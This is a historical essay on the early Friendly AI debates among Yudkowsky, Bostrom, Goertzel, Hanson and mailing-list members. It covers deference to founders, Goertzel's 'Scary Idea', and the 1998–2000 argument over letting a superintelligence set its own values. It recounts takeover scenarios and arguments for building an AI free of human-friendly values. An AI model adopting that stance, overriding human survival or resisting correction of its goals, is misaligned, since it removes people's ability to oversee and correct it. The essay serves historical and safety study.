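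Another AI researcher, Pei Wang, kept the phrase "friendly AI" but changed its meaning. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, he told Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, that a friendly AI would result mainly from education, not design. He also said most AGI researchers did not accept Yudkowsky's approach.

Not every shared term came from the founder whose position it described. Vinge was writing about hard and soft takeoffs on the Extropians list before SL4 existed. In the book of the 2008 debate on Overcoming Bias, Hanson, who was arguing against the idea, wrote the first post with "Foom" in its title. He used the word again in "Emulations Go Foom", about software copies of human brains, a technology he took more seriously. A critic's use of one of these words is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that a founder imposed it on him.

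### The reading list

Yudkowsky's early technical essay *Coding a Transhuman AI* described a "seed AI", a program meant to improve its own design. He relied on it in *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, his answer to More, Hanson and others who had taken part in the 1998 discussion of Vinge. More had questioned the assumption that human-level AI would immediately become superhuman. Yudkowsky urges sceptical readers to study the seed AI he analyses, so someone with a general doubt about takeoff now had a technical design to read. He did summarise some of it for them, and the 1,500-word limit on his contribution to the original discussion gave him a reason to write at length here.

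*Creating Friendly AI* was much longer. The later PDF runs to nearly 280 pages, including a 14-page list of frequently asked questions and a glossary of about 46 pages. Goertzel's judgment that it was "the most intelligent writing about AI" he had read in many years appears near the front. When Yudkowsky circulated a draft in 2001, he asked people to check the list of questions before sending comments, because he had already heard many of them.

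Yudkowsky had earlier used a cruder filter for his restricted list of 1999, which required applicants to be able to spell. In *Singularitarians policy*, Yudkowsky (1999) called this an "easy cluefulness metric" and excused people writing in a foreign language. SL4 had no such test, but in 2002 he described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list.

On LessWrong the reading list became the Sequences, Yudkowsky's blog posts arranged into series. Readers sometimes recommended them in place of an answer. In the comments on *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), for example, an anonymous critic argued that an AI knows the world only through its sensors, which makes it very hard to give it a goal about real objects. An AI told to make paperclips might satisfy its goal by putting one paperclip in a box of mirrors. A reader disputed the critic's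 use of the phrase "strongly superhuman", then urged him to "read and ponder this sequence", apparently one about how politics distorts people's thinking. That sequence could not have settled a question about sensors, but the reader was partly responding to the critic's claim that the institute's staff were incompetent. Loosemore had received similar advice on SL4 to read the literature.

Required reading makes sense because every field expects newcomers to learn its terms, and experts who keep answering the same beginner's questions have less time for new ones. Friendly AI also had no textbook or degree course. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI* pointed out that its ideas had developed mainly in conversation and on mailing lists, and thought that all new areas of research began this way.

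A conversation from May 2011 shows how shared reading could help. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype and an early supporter of the institute. According to the edited record (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn said the institute's most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI in the first place. It was the first group to bring the problem to his attention, and he had found that AI developers were not necessarily aware of it. He also said he knew only a limited part of its research.

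Karnofsky asked why a powerful AI could not just report the likely results of different actions, as Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car. Tallinn thanked him for raising a scenario he hadn't considered, and replied the next day that he thought such a program would be unstable, because someone could easily connect it to another program that acted on its predictions. When Tallinn cited a Yudkowsky essay on the difficulty of stating wishes safely, Karnofsky already knew it and could say at once that it applied to an AI designed to bring about an outcome, but not to one designed only to report.

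The shared reading helped Tallinn and Karnofsky find their disagreement quickly, but Tallinn still meant to consult an authority about it. He wrote that he was not well versed in the intricacies and hoped to run Karnofsky's arguments by Bostrom the following week.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted the terms themselves. He found the framework of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that he thought the concepts would most likely not apply at all to what happened. Reading more of the institute's work might have cleared up the vagueness, but it could not have shown that future AI would fit the categories.

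### Minsky and the missing academics

Yudkowsky's message about Marvin Minsky is an early example of how he decided whose opinion to pursue. In October 2000, Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, told the Extropians that Minsky was definitely thinking about the dangers of AI, since he had attended Yudkowsky's talk on the subject at a Foresight Institute gathering. Yudkowsky answered that Minsky was still at the stage of a subgoal "stomping on a supergoal", meaning that a step toward a goal overrides the goal itself. He saw no sign that Minsky had learned anything from the talk or wanted to discuss it with anyone. "I've written him off," he wrote, "unless something new pops up."

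This account is Yudkowsky's alone, and it rests on one talk and one remark. He thought Minsky's example, in which an AI kills everyone to protect its work on a mathematical problem, was elementary, but he did not say it was wrong. Twelve years later Muehlhauser explained the danger to Goertzel with a machine whose final goal was to solve the Riemann hypothesis and which would pursue it "by whatever means necessary". This is very close to Minsky's example, with a different problem about prime numbers. Yudkowsky may have been right that Minsky had more to learn, but he had dismissed a famous AI researcher who already understood a danger that the institute would spend years explaining to others.

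He evidently did not require agreement, because in the same message he still planned to argue with Goertzel, who expected a slow takeoff but had read *Coding a Transhuman AI*.

The question of who counted as informed came up again on LessWrong after the philosopher David Chalmers spoke at the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit. Hanson asked Yudkowsky why most academic experts who had considered his main arguments did not accept his main claims. Yudkowsky replied that he knew of no academics, apart from Hanson and Bostrom's circle, who had even tried to consider them. Hanson said he was relying on informal conversations with specialists in AI and economic growth, but he would not name them, which made his premise hard to check.

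A panel of the main American association of AI researchers had publicly reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky gave this little weight because he saw no sign that the panel had broken the problem into parts and examined each one. He said he would take notice of anyone who proposed a different model of the feedback and showed that it fitted the historical evidence equally well, whether or not that person had read his work. His example was Chalmers, an outsider who had analysed the question piece by piece. A person could therefore count as informed by this standard without having read the Sequences.

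Hanson, who had written about rational disagreement for years, thought Yudkowsky was making the conversation impossible. Yudkowsky had neither put his key arguments in a compact paper for a standard journal nor asked the panel's members for their reasons. Hanson saw this as a contest over status, with each side waiting for the other to approach first. Yudkowsky replied that he simply expected senior researchers to ignore him. He said that if Eric Horvitz of the panel ever asked, he would send him a chapter he had written for a book co-edited by Bostrom, and then organise the relevant blog posts.

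Yudkowsky was entitled to ask the panel for its reasons, since a verdict without them is hard to learn from. But he could not infer much from experts' failure to engage with his arguments when he had not published them where experts were likely to read them. Hanson argued more generally in *Contrarian Excuses* that honest contrarians should admit that standard views are more accurate on average, and that outsiders should start by giving the contrarian view a lower probability.

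### Goertzel on the lists

It would be hard to accuse Goertzel of skipping the reading. In January 2001 he and Yudkowsky were debating whether a friendly AI would remain friendly. Yudkowsky noted that the version of the paper Goertzel had contained only a quick summary of how the system would work, and Goertzel replied that he was waiting for the rest. In *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather* (Goertzel, 2001), an archive of his messages, he guessed that AIs might end up indifferent to humans even if their designers programmed them to be warm. He thought this might be an "inexorable attractor", a state they would eventually reach from many starting points. Yudkowsky asked what forces would create it.

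Yudkowsky and Goertzel read each other's work. By May 2002 Yudkowsky had read the Novamente manuscript, and in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality* (Yudkowsky, 2002) he singled out a proposal new to their discussions, that an AI's basic values would be very abstract and its derived values concrete. That same month, in a message quoted in *Re: supergoal stability*, Goertzel compared predictions about an AI's goals to early arguments about the stability of the weather, which chaos theory had superseded. "All we are giving are heuristic arguments," he wrote, including himself. His own proposals could also be vague. When someone asked in June which algorithms would let an AI absorb human patterns of thought through interaction, Goertzel answered that Novamente's general learning mechanisms would do it with appropriate settings.

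In a later exchange on another mailing list, Yudkowsky told Goertzel that AI morality had no significant probability of going right by accident. Goertzel said that none of Yudkowsky's published writings had shown this, and Yudkowsky agreed. He said his conclusion came from a large body of unpublished theory that he could not set out in anything shorter than a book, and that Goertzel would have to decide how much weight to give it without the knowledge needed to judge it directly.

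He suggested that when an expert's reasoning is too long to follow, people should check the conclusions they can and use the results to decide how far to trust the rest. As a sample, he offered a problem that he said would defeat AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Goertzel, who was writing between other jobs, said he had not had time to think hard about AIXI.

Yudkowsky was now asking for a degree of deference, and the procedure he proposed was sensible. But being right about AIXI would have shown that he understood formal models of agents. It would have shown much less about how likely a disaster was. His later advice to look at the argument instead of the authority could not help Goertzel, because Goertzel had no argument to look at. On LessWrong, Yudkowsky would expect the AI panel to show its reasoning before he gave its conclusion much weight.

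### The "Scary Idea"

In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, provided the first money for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the institute. The only project he directed there was OpenCog, and he gave up the title after the institute decided the project was outside its focus. He was still an adviser in October 2010, when he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010).

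The immediate cause of Ben Goertzel's essay was a flood of comments on his blog. Readers influenced by the Singularity Institute told him that building AGI without a proof of its safety was equivalent to killing everyone, and one compared it to the Holocaust. In the full essay, carried on the website of the technology think tank IEET, he defined the Scary Idea as the claim that progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He said that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics and had found no clear logical argument for this claim, but that he would revise the essay if anyone had a link to one.

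So he constructed the argument himself, from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably drift into having little respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and humans will have little hope of stopping it.
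4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises. He found the first premise reasonably plausible. He rejected the second because human values had changed repeatedly and already took many forms, which suggested to him that they were robust. On the third, he thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely until an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, which he expected to happen somewhat gradually. He had no strong sense of the probability in the fourth, and wanted researchers to learn more by experimenting with early systems. He also doubted that it was feasible to prove a system safe, partly because nobody knew how to turn "safety" into a precise mathematical goal.

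Goertzel said that Hanson, Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil did not accept the Scary Idea either. This was doubtful, at least for Bostrom. Yudkowsky had told Hanson that, as far as he knew, Bostrom did not particularly disagree with him, and by 2015 Goertzel was describing parts of Bostrom's book as a version of the Scary Idea.

Hanson's response, *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, shows how shared terms can hide a disagreement. He was "pretty skeptical" that one unnoticed machine in a basement would take over the world within a month. But he expected machine intelligence to make the world economy suddenly grow faster, and he thought competition would produce creatures whose values differed from ours. He wrote that "in this sense" he saw a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI as likely. A reader who noticed only the familiar terms might have counted him as a supporter of the institute, though he saw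 little point in trying to prevent the outcome.

A commenter on Hanson's post argued that a program can store its goal in one place and solve problems in another, as a pocket calculator does, and that nothing prevents the problem-solving part from becoming far more powerful while the goal stays the same. This argument shows that a very intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, but not that one probably would. Michael Anissimov, who had long worked at the institute, told Goertzel that he would write up a rigorous case for the full claim. Goertzel said in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) that neither Anissimov nor anyone else there had done so by March 2012.

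### Whether the institute answered him

Muehlhauser began that dialogue by suggesting that he and Goertzel disagreed about how to reason. He asked whether Goertzel had grounds to reject logic and probability theory, citing a tweet in which Goertzel had quoted William Burroughs on the failure of rational thought. Goertzel said he had mostly found the line funny. They spent much of the first part on the philosophy of science before reaching Goertzel's essay.

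Muehlhauser conceded that the institute lacked a clear, formal argument for its main positions, writing, "I have the same complaint." Chalmers had published a careful philosophical paper on the Singularity in 2010, and Muehlhauser wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written it ten years earlier. Goertzel said that when he challenged the institute's positions, people tended to say that the arguments were implicit in LessWrong and that he would find them if he studied it "long and hard enough". No critic can meet this requirement, because anyone who still disagrees can be told that he has not studied enough.

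Muehlhauser had co-written two papers since joining in September 2011, and offered one of them, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", as the institute's latest statement of its basic ideas. Goertzel agreed with most of it, but the paper said only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value, and he had asked for an argument that this was highly likely.

They came closer to the point in April, when they discussed Bostrom's paper "The Superintelligent Will". Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, and that a wide range of goals would give an AI the same intermediate aims. Goertzel called the paper "admirably crisp" and thought its conclusions followed from its assumptions, which he did not accept. He had little interest in what was possible in principle, and he objected that "a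 wide range" of goals did not mean nearly all feasible ones. Muehlhauser then made the stronger claim directly, arguing that because human wishes are complex, fragile and poorly understood, a machine far better than us at achieving its goals would "almost certainly" be working toward something we did not want.

Goertzel doubted that it would be useful to describe such a mind as optimising anything. He also thought a superintelligence would be very unlikely to keep a "stupid" goal, such as turning the universe into images of Mickey Mouse, though he admitted he could not define "stupid" rigorously. In his last message he said that both men's intuitions were much stronger than their arguments, including his own intuition that OpenCog would turn out well. But he thought a rough intuition was enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's required a much better argument.

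Goertzel's complaint was fair in 2010, and the institute's director agreed with much of it. The later papers partly met it, because they stated assumptions that he could identify and reject. Bostrom's book went further, and Goertzel wrote in 2015 that it presented the Scary Idea more rigorously than anyone at the institute had. But he thought its arguments were no stronger, because they showed only that a catastrophe was possible, not that it was probable. By then he was disputing the quality of an argument that anyone could read, which had not been true when he wrote the essay.

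It is less clear that Goertzel's criticism caused the change. Muehlhauser named Chalmers's paper as the model he had wanted, and Hanson had asked Yudkowsky for a compact, publishable statement before Goertzel's essay appeared. Yudkowsky had admitted to Goertzel years earlier that his own published writings did not establish the claim, but Goertzel was still asking for the argument in 2012.

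## An early objection that proved right: Bostrom and Yudkowsky on machine morality, 1998–2000

The cause of an earlier and much larger change in Yudkowsky's views is just as hard to establish. In 1998 he wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, and thought it would be wrong to give it values that favoured humans. By 2001 he was designing Friendly AI. Bostrom, then a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, had pointed out the flaw in the 1998 plan on the Extropians list that December. He argued that a superintelligence might know what is good and still not want to do it, so its designers would have to make it want to. Yudkowsky rejected this at the time, and he did not mention Bostrom when he described his first doubt in an essay ten years later.

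### The exchange of December 1998

Paul Hughes, another list member, had told Yudkowsky that he would choose his own survival over logic every time. Yudkowsky (1998) replied on 2 December that anyone who put survival first was "embracing a set of genetic puppet strings". He saw no reason to trust human desires, which evolution had produced. He thought that questions about which goals were right had real answers, much as there are real objects behind what people see, and he compared choosing a wrong goal to hallucinating.

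Yudkowsky did not claim to know the answers. He thought a superintelligence would be better at finding them, so he wanted to build one and let it decide. He was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology to let a single person destroy the world. Two days later he told Hughes that he would stand by this choice even if he knew it would kill everyone. Assuming that moral terms meant anything, he gave a 98% probability that the Singularity was good and a 40% probability that human awareness was. Hughes still found it illogical to prefer an unknowable Singularity to oneself.

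Finney asked what "absolute morality" could mean. If a moral system is a program that ranks possible actions, there are infinitely many such programs, and something has to single out the right one. Yudkowsky admitted he did not know whether objective morality existed, but said he hoped it did.

Bostrom (1998) joined the discussion on 4 December with *Re: Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*, disputing Yudkowsky's assumption that nobody yet knew what the objective morality was. He argued that probably everyone on the list knew it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If people already know some moral truths, he wrote, one of them might be that everyone now alive should have a chance to survive the Singularity. In that case, it would be right to postpone the Singularity by a year if doing so would greatly improve that chance.

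Yudkowsky thought there was no need to settle this in advance, because if saving the people now alive was truly right, a superintelligence would work that out and act accordingly. He did notice a gap in the argument, since superintelligences might turn out not to be bound by morality. In that case, he wrote, "we have a REAL problem", but he could see no way to find out without trying it.

Bostrom's main objection was that a superintelligence might know what is good without being motivated to do it. He was willing to suppose that a sufficiently intelligent being could tell good from bad, but some very intelligent humans are wicked, and he saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above some level of intelligence. He concluded that people should build strong moral drives into superintelligences, preferably tied to a moral system that valued human survival highly.

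### Yudkowsky's counterarguments

Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer" on 6 December. He first warned that the values might be specified badly. An AI that highly valued human survival but defined "human" too rigidly might keep people alive for billions of years while forbidding them to move their minds into computers or even to relieve their boredom, and he said he would prefer a quick death to that.

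Bostrom (1998) thought the risk was slim and that good safeguards could reduce it further. One possible safeguard was a clause letting humans or their descendants overrule the AI's other laws by democratic decision. He also expected a superintelligence to understand how people intended their moral terms to apply. But by his own argument, understanding what people intended would not give the AI the goal of following it. The designers would still have to specify that goal correctly, so Yudkowsky's worry was a problem for Bostrom's plan.

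Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if an AI's built-in values conflicted with moral truths it had discovered. The AI might try to "remove the source of the conflict", which could mean removing people. Designers do have to worry about conflicts among an AI's goals, but this one would arise only if discovering a moral truth gave the AI a motive to obey it, and Bostrom had just questioned that.

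Another worry was that small errors in the initial values might grow as the AI became more intelligent, until it was both brilliant and insane. This is also a real difficulty, but Yudkowsky's own plan handled it no better. He hoped that an AI seeking correct answers would converge on the truth, so that its early errors would cancel out. If AIs don't converge on moral truth in this way, nothing would correct the errors of an AI that lacked human-friendly values.

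Yudkowsky's weakest argument was his estimate of a 1% chance that constraints on AI could get people into "paradise" when they would otherwise be exterminated. He thought the plan would also require people either to give up enhancing their own intelligence or to accept the same constraints themselves, which would reduce the chance by another factor of 100. He did not explain how he arrived at either number. Even if the first was right, someone who would otherwise die should prefer a 1% chance of survival to none. The estimate counts against built-in values only if those values also make something worse than death more likely, as in his example of the immortal people.

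Finally, Yudkowsky said that making sure superintelligences were kind to humans would be as immoral as torturing children to death. Bostrom suggested that they agree to disagree. He wrote that even if favouring human survival were slightly immoral, people should do it because they want to survive, and that he would not vote for a policy of "martyrdom". He also saw favouring human survival as a kind of moral insurance, in case human life turned out to have great value.

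They also disagreed about how much control anyone would have over the Singularity. Yudkowsky compared it to an enormous truck that nobody could stop or divert, while Bostrom wanted to climb aboard early and get into the driver's seat. Yudkowsky was plainly willing to face the objection. When Bostrom tried to put off the question of how to control a superintelligence, Yudkowsky begged him to discuss it immediately, and Bostrom said he hoped to write a paper on it over Christmas.

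On 11 January, in a discussion of subjective morality, Yudkowsky set out three rules of a philosophy he called Externalism: morality is a fact independent of observers, nobody yet knows what it is, and it is probably as strange as quantum physics. The next day he offered to define objective morality as "the set of choices made by an SI" (superintelligence). Under that definition a superintelligence could never be immoral, so Bostrom's question would disappear, but people would have no reason to feel safer.

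### The "Posthuman mind control" thread

The argument resumed in February, when Bostrom (1999), in *The FAQ is completed!*, presented an introduction to transhumanism more than 15,000 words long. It suggested that people could make tolerance and respect for human well-being part of an "inviolable moral code" in an AI's programming. Yudkowsky asked him to add that some people considered this a "hideous mistake". He said this faction included at least himself and a list member named Billy Brown, and perhaps the roboticist Hans Moravec. Bostrom quoted passages from Moravec's latest book that favoured building robots to be nice. He suggested that Yudkowsky's comment belonged in a web annotation tool, though he accepted Yudkowsky's additions to the section on whether immortality would be boring.

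Brown supported Yudkowsky, and observed that the responses so far were "generally unfavorable". He thought that programming a moral code into a thinking being was mind control, as wrong as doing it to a child, and that it would not work for long on a society of beings that could modify themselves. A member who wrote as den Otter answered that parents already programme their children this way. But den Otter thought that building separate superintelligences at all would be a big mistake, and wanted humans to become superintelligent themselves.

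Bostrom explained to Brown that he did not mean coercion. The AI could be free to think about morality and even change its fundamental values, but it would not want to change them, just as a person who cares about others does not want to stop caring. Within an hour and a half, Brown replied, "Ah. I see," and blamed the misunderstanding on the word "inviolable". He now thought it reasonable to give high priority to a few core ideas, such as not killing people without a pressing reason.

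This was uptake, a change in someone's stated view or plan that can be traced to an objection. Brown's message came soon after Bostrom's, quoted it, and gave the reason for the change. But the change was limited. The next morning Brown asked how anyone could ensure that an AI would not violate its directives. An AI that began with "harming humans is wrong" might extend the rule to all living things and blow up a McDonald's to save the cows. It might also rewrite the part of itself that interpreted its values. Michael Lorrey expected a more intelligent AI to be more logical and therefore more predictable, and proposed giving it a "conscience" that it could not edit directly.

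Bostrom thought designers could easily prevent cases like the McDonald's one by making a superintelligence want to interpret its values as its creators had intended. He was too optimistic about how easy this would be, for the reason already given. Brown answered that people with the same philosophy still argue, so a set of principles does not determine what someone will decide. He expected an AI's values to change gradually as it met new situations. If it ended up with a morality that people disliked, he wrote, their own values would have led there. Bostrom replied that if AIs evolved selfish values and annihilated humanity, people had a right to expect more.

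Yudkowsky claimed to have a formal result showing that an AI would generate its own goals whatever goals it started with. Bostrom wrote "What?!?" and then proposed a compromise. Designers would give the AI respect for human rights as a starting value and let it change its values once it was wise enough. If there was an objective morality, the AI would find it and replace its starting values with it. Bostrom argued that Yudkowsky, on his own assumptions, should therefore have nothing to fear from human-friendly starting values. He added that early AIs that did not fully understand what they were doing would need cruder restraints as well.

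On 25 February Bostrom restated the argument for searching for objective morality. If there are no objective values, every action is worth zero, so it does not matter what anyone does. If there are some, it is worth finding out what they are. Therefore there is nothing to lose by searching. He objected that someone who knows nothing about objective values cannot assume that the search is good, because it might be the worst possible thing to do. He also thought that rational people act on the preferences they have, so someone with no wish to find objective values is not irrational for ignoring them.

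Less than seven hours later, Yudkowsky proposed forgetting about objective morality. He wrote that an AI could operate without any initial goals, and that simplicity was a reason to leave them out. He thought superintelligences probably had no goal systems, because these were features of human minds. Bostrom replied that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, so an intelligent system must have goals, though it need not have emotions. He imagined a military commander who feels nothing and still wants to defeat the enemy.

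Bostrom and Yudkowsky spent the following days discussing whether a rational agent ever changes its fundamental values. Yudkowsky said his own had changed from surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about a Singularity, and then to "do what is right". Bostrom thought this last goal was almost empty, like a goal of doing the best thing to do. Yudkowsky had also said he would not let badly programmed AIs less intelligent than humans wipe out humanity, so Bostrom asked whether this applied to more intelligent ones. Yudkowsky was content to let those make their own judgments. He would oppose any attempt to wipe out humanity, but he thought a being intelligent enough to do it without risk of a mistake should be able to overcome his opposition.

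Bostrom used an imaginary robot called RatioBot to explain what he meant by a fundamental value. RatioBot has a list that assigns a number to each possible state of its world. It simulates every sequence of ten moves and carries out the one that leads to the state with the highest number. A cleverer version also picks intermediate goals, which change as its plans change, but the list stays the same. RatioBot's ability to plan does not determine which numbers are on the list. Bostrom admitted that the human mind does not work this way. In the same message, on 4 March, he said it was still an open question whether an AI's values would inevitably change, as Yudkowsky believed.

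The example is simple, but it makes the point about intelligence and goals that Bostrom later argued in "The Superintelligent Will". His objection proved right only in the sense that it eventually persuaded Yudkowsky and other researchers, since nobody has been able to test the claim on a superintelligence.

### Dan Fabulich's third possibility

On 24 March, Dan Fabulich found another fault in the "nothing to lose" argument. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (Fabulich, 1999), he pointed out that goals might have value to particular people and to nobody else, a possibility left out by "some goals have value" and "all goals have zero value". If so, an AI that broke Fabulich down for spare parts could be right by its own goals while he was right to oppose it.

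A little algebra shows why this matters. Let p be the probability that there are objective values, and V the value of building the AI if there are. In Yudkowsky's version the only other possibility is worth zero, so the expected value is pV, which is positive as long as V is. Now let q be the probability that values are personal, and S the value of the AI to Fabulich in that case. The total is

pV + qS

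If p is 50%, V is 10, q is 30% and S is −100, the total is 5 − 30 = −25. The numbers are invented, and objective and personal values may not belong on the same scale. But Fabulich could no longer ignore cases where there is no objective morality.

Yudkowsky replied the same morning that he would not go over this again, mostly because Fabulich was criticising an outdated section of his design. He had "decoupled" the AI's temporary goals from objective morality. The AI would now assume only that one option was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. This did not answer Fabulich's complaint that the most correct option to the AI might be to use him for parts.

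The next day, though, Yudkowsky sent Lorrey part of an unpublished section of *Coding a Transhuman AI* that listed precautions for an AI that was still fallible. One was that a human should look over any tampering with the AI's goals. He warned that a small error could grow because the AI "won't want to change it back". The precautions were to last until the AI became superintelligent. A month earlier, Bostrom had proposed restraints for early AIs and argued that an AI would not want to change its fundamental values. Yudkowsky credited nobody, and he still intended to leave the final decisions to a superintelligence.

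### Who took which side

By then about a dozen members had commented on some part of Yudkowsky's plan. James Ganong and Scott Badger had disputed objective morality in January, and Keith Elis had shared Yudkowsky's doubt that liking happiness is a rational reason to value it. In March, Yudkowsky regarded Lee Daniel Crocker as an ally. Lyle Burkhead partly agreed in April, while Bryan Moss joked about his own egoism.

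| Member | Position | Supported Yudkowsky's plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Build in human-friendly values | No |
| Hughes | Put his own survival first | No |
| Finney | Doubted that "absolute morality" meant anything | Doubtful |
| Ganong and Badger | Rejected an objective morality | Doubtful |
| den Otter | Delay the Singularity until he could become superintelligent himself | No |
| Lorrey | Give the AI a protected conscience | No |
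| Fabulich | Personal goals count even without objective ones | No, unless Yudkowsky fixed the argument |
| Burkhead | Agreed in general, but preferred to improve human intelligence | Partly |
| Brown | Explain human morality to AIs and let them decide | Mostly |
| Elis and Crocker | Sympathetic to his reasoning | Apparently |

This is not a poll, since people with objections have more reason to post. Still, it is hard to find deference in it. Brown was Yudkowsky's most active supporter in the February thread, and he gave his own reasons and accepted part of Bostrom's reply. Den Otter told Yudkowsky that if objective morality required his death, it could "kiss my ass". He also thought Yudkowsky exaggerated the danger of war fought with nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky expected before 2015. (Ben Garfinkel later took up Yudkowsky's forecasting record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk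 Estimates*.)

Yudkowsky tried to rank the members. In January he welcomed Elis to a "very small group" of people he guessed were relatively sane. He named Brown and Crocker, listed More as a possibility, and thought there were almost certainly no more than twenty. He left out Bostrom, though he said he had forgotten quite a few people. Members who agreed with him could therefore expect some praise, but the list's members did not show the ranking much reverence. Bostrom asked in February whether he might one day make the list of "semi-sane persons", and in March Crocker joked about being on both the sane list and a list of dangerous people. Yudkowsky told Crocker he was only on the sane one.

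In a 2008 comment on *The Rhythm of Disagreement*, Hanson told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky took disagreement more seriously from people who already agreed with him on key topics and had impressed him technically. Yudkowsky admitted that the method was "incestuous" but asked what would work better. Such a habit could have made Bostrom's objection easier to dismiss, but in 1999 Yudkowsky answered Bostrom at length and praised his picture of AI as "reasonably alien".

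Yudkowsky was a prolific member of More's list at this time, but he had no institute and could not remove anyone. Bostrom controlled the FAQ, and Yudkowsky had to ask him for changes. So neither moderation nor deference can explain why the mistake lasted. Members clearly told Yudkowsky about it, but he did not accept the correction. Someone who resists correction without authority may well keep resisting once he has some, and a forum with freer debate would not necessarily have helped.

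### How Yudkowsky remembered it

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of essays on Overcoming Bias in 2008. He referred to his earlier selves by year, and wrote that "Eliezer1997" believed any superintelligence would do what was right. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he called his old view of morality a mysterious answer to a mysterious question.

*That Tiny Note of Discord* describes Yudkowsky's first doubt, which he dated to 2000. It occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He immediately answered that if nothing is right, respecting their preference isn't right either. But these people would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wish, and he hated the idea of a fight over the Singularity.

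Yudkowsky also thought of Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute and would presumably rather live whether or not life had meaning. He did not want Atkins to regret his generosity. He considered that Atkins might never find out, but rejected the thought as one a villain would have. He began working on a backup morality for the AI and, for the first time, had to think about how a programmer would write one. He later decided that his reasons for starting had mattered much less than the practice he got.

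The institute dates from July 2000, so if Yudkowsky remembered the order correctly, he had this thought at least a year and a half after Bostrom's objection. The thought resembles what members had already told him. Fabulich had said that people have reason to oppose an AI that ignores their personal goals. Bostrom had said that people want to survive whether or not it is moral. He had also called human-friendly values a form of insurance and proposed them as a default that an AI could replace if it found something better.

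Yudkowsky still did not think he had been wrong. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, in 2001 he regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life was meaningless. This let him admit a 10% chance that he had been mistaken, then 20%, without having to rethink everything. He dropped an idea for a huge open-source AI project but still wanted the institute to start coding as soon as it had enough money. He thought small changes of opinion had let him repair his arguments and keep his plan. The archive shows him doing this as early as February 1999, when he set objective morality aside and found another reason to leave out human-friendly goals.

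In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky dated the final break to about 2002. He was writing a science-fiction story about a physical device that forced certain outcomes without thinking about them. Comparing it with human intelligence and natural selection led him to the general idea of an optimization process, which squeezes the future into a narrow range of possibilities. Such a process could steer toward anything, depending on what its designers put in. He wrote that he had failed "for six damned years" to see that his old AI design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

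None of these three essays mentions the objections of Bostrom or Fabulich. The only critic they name is Emil Gilliam, who asked in 2002 whether Yudkowsky's designs for AI were too close to the human mind. Yudkowsky had dismissed the question, and in the essay he treated his old answer as a poor excuse. He was evidently willing to admit that a critic had been right, but he credited the science-fiction story with changing his mind.

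Yudkowsky acknowledged that his memory of the period was unreliable. He could not stand to read his old writing, was unsure of the order of events, and had already been corrected once by people who were there. He recalled forming his 1996–2000 strategies in the "total absence" of Friendly AI as a consideration. The name did not exist in 1998, but Bostrom had described the idea to him and they had argued about it for months. Perhaps he meant that he had settled on his strategy before anyone raised it. One commenter thought most of the change had happened about a year earlier than Yudkowsky placed it, and remembered feeling "intense relief" when *Creating Friendly AI* appeared, so at least one person had been worried about the earlier plan.

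Another commenter, Roko, thought Yudkowsky had become too enthusiastic about optimization processes and that most of "the singularity community" seemed to have followed him. If that was true, people took up his new view far more readily than the Extropians had taken up his old one. Deference may explain the difference, since he had become a founder by then, but he also had a better argument. The later messages of Brown, Elis and Crocker would be a fairer test of deference, because they had sided with him before he changed his mind.

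### Whether the objection worked

The objection may have worked slowly. Yudkowsky's precautions of March 1999 resemble Bostrom's restraints for early AIs and came only a month after them, and his backup morality of 2000 resembles Bostrom's compromise even more closely. People often absorb an idea during an argument and forget where they got it, especially if they were arguing against it. If so, a critic should state an objection clearly and not be discouraged when the founder rejects it. But a group that relied on this would have to wait. Yudkowsky took between one and two years to have his first doubt and about two more to abandon the old plan. The delay did little damage because he had no means of building a superintelligence, but in a hard takeoff a correction two years late would be useless.

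The objection may instead have had no effect. In an SL4 message of December 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that he would have been just as mistaken about the benevolence of superintelligences if people on the Extropians list had not "bugged" him about it. He put more blame on his parents and others who had repeatedly told him when he was younger that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, and arguing against it had prepared him to make the opposite mistake about AI.

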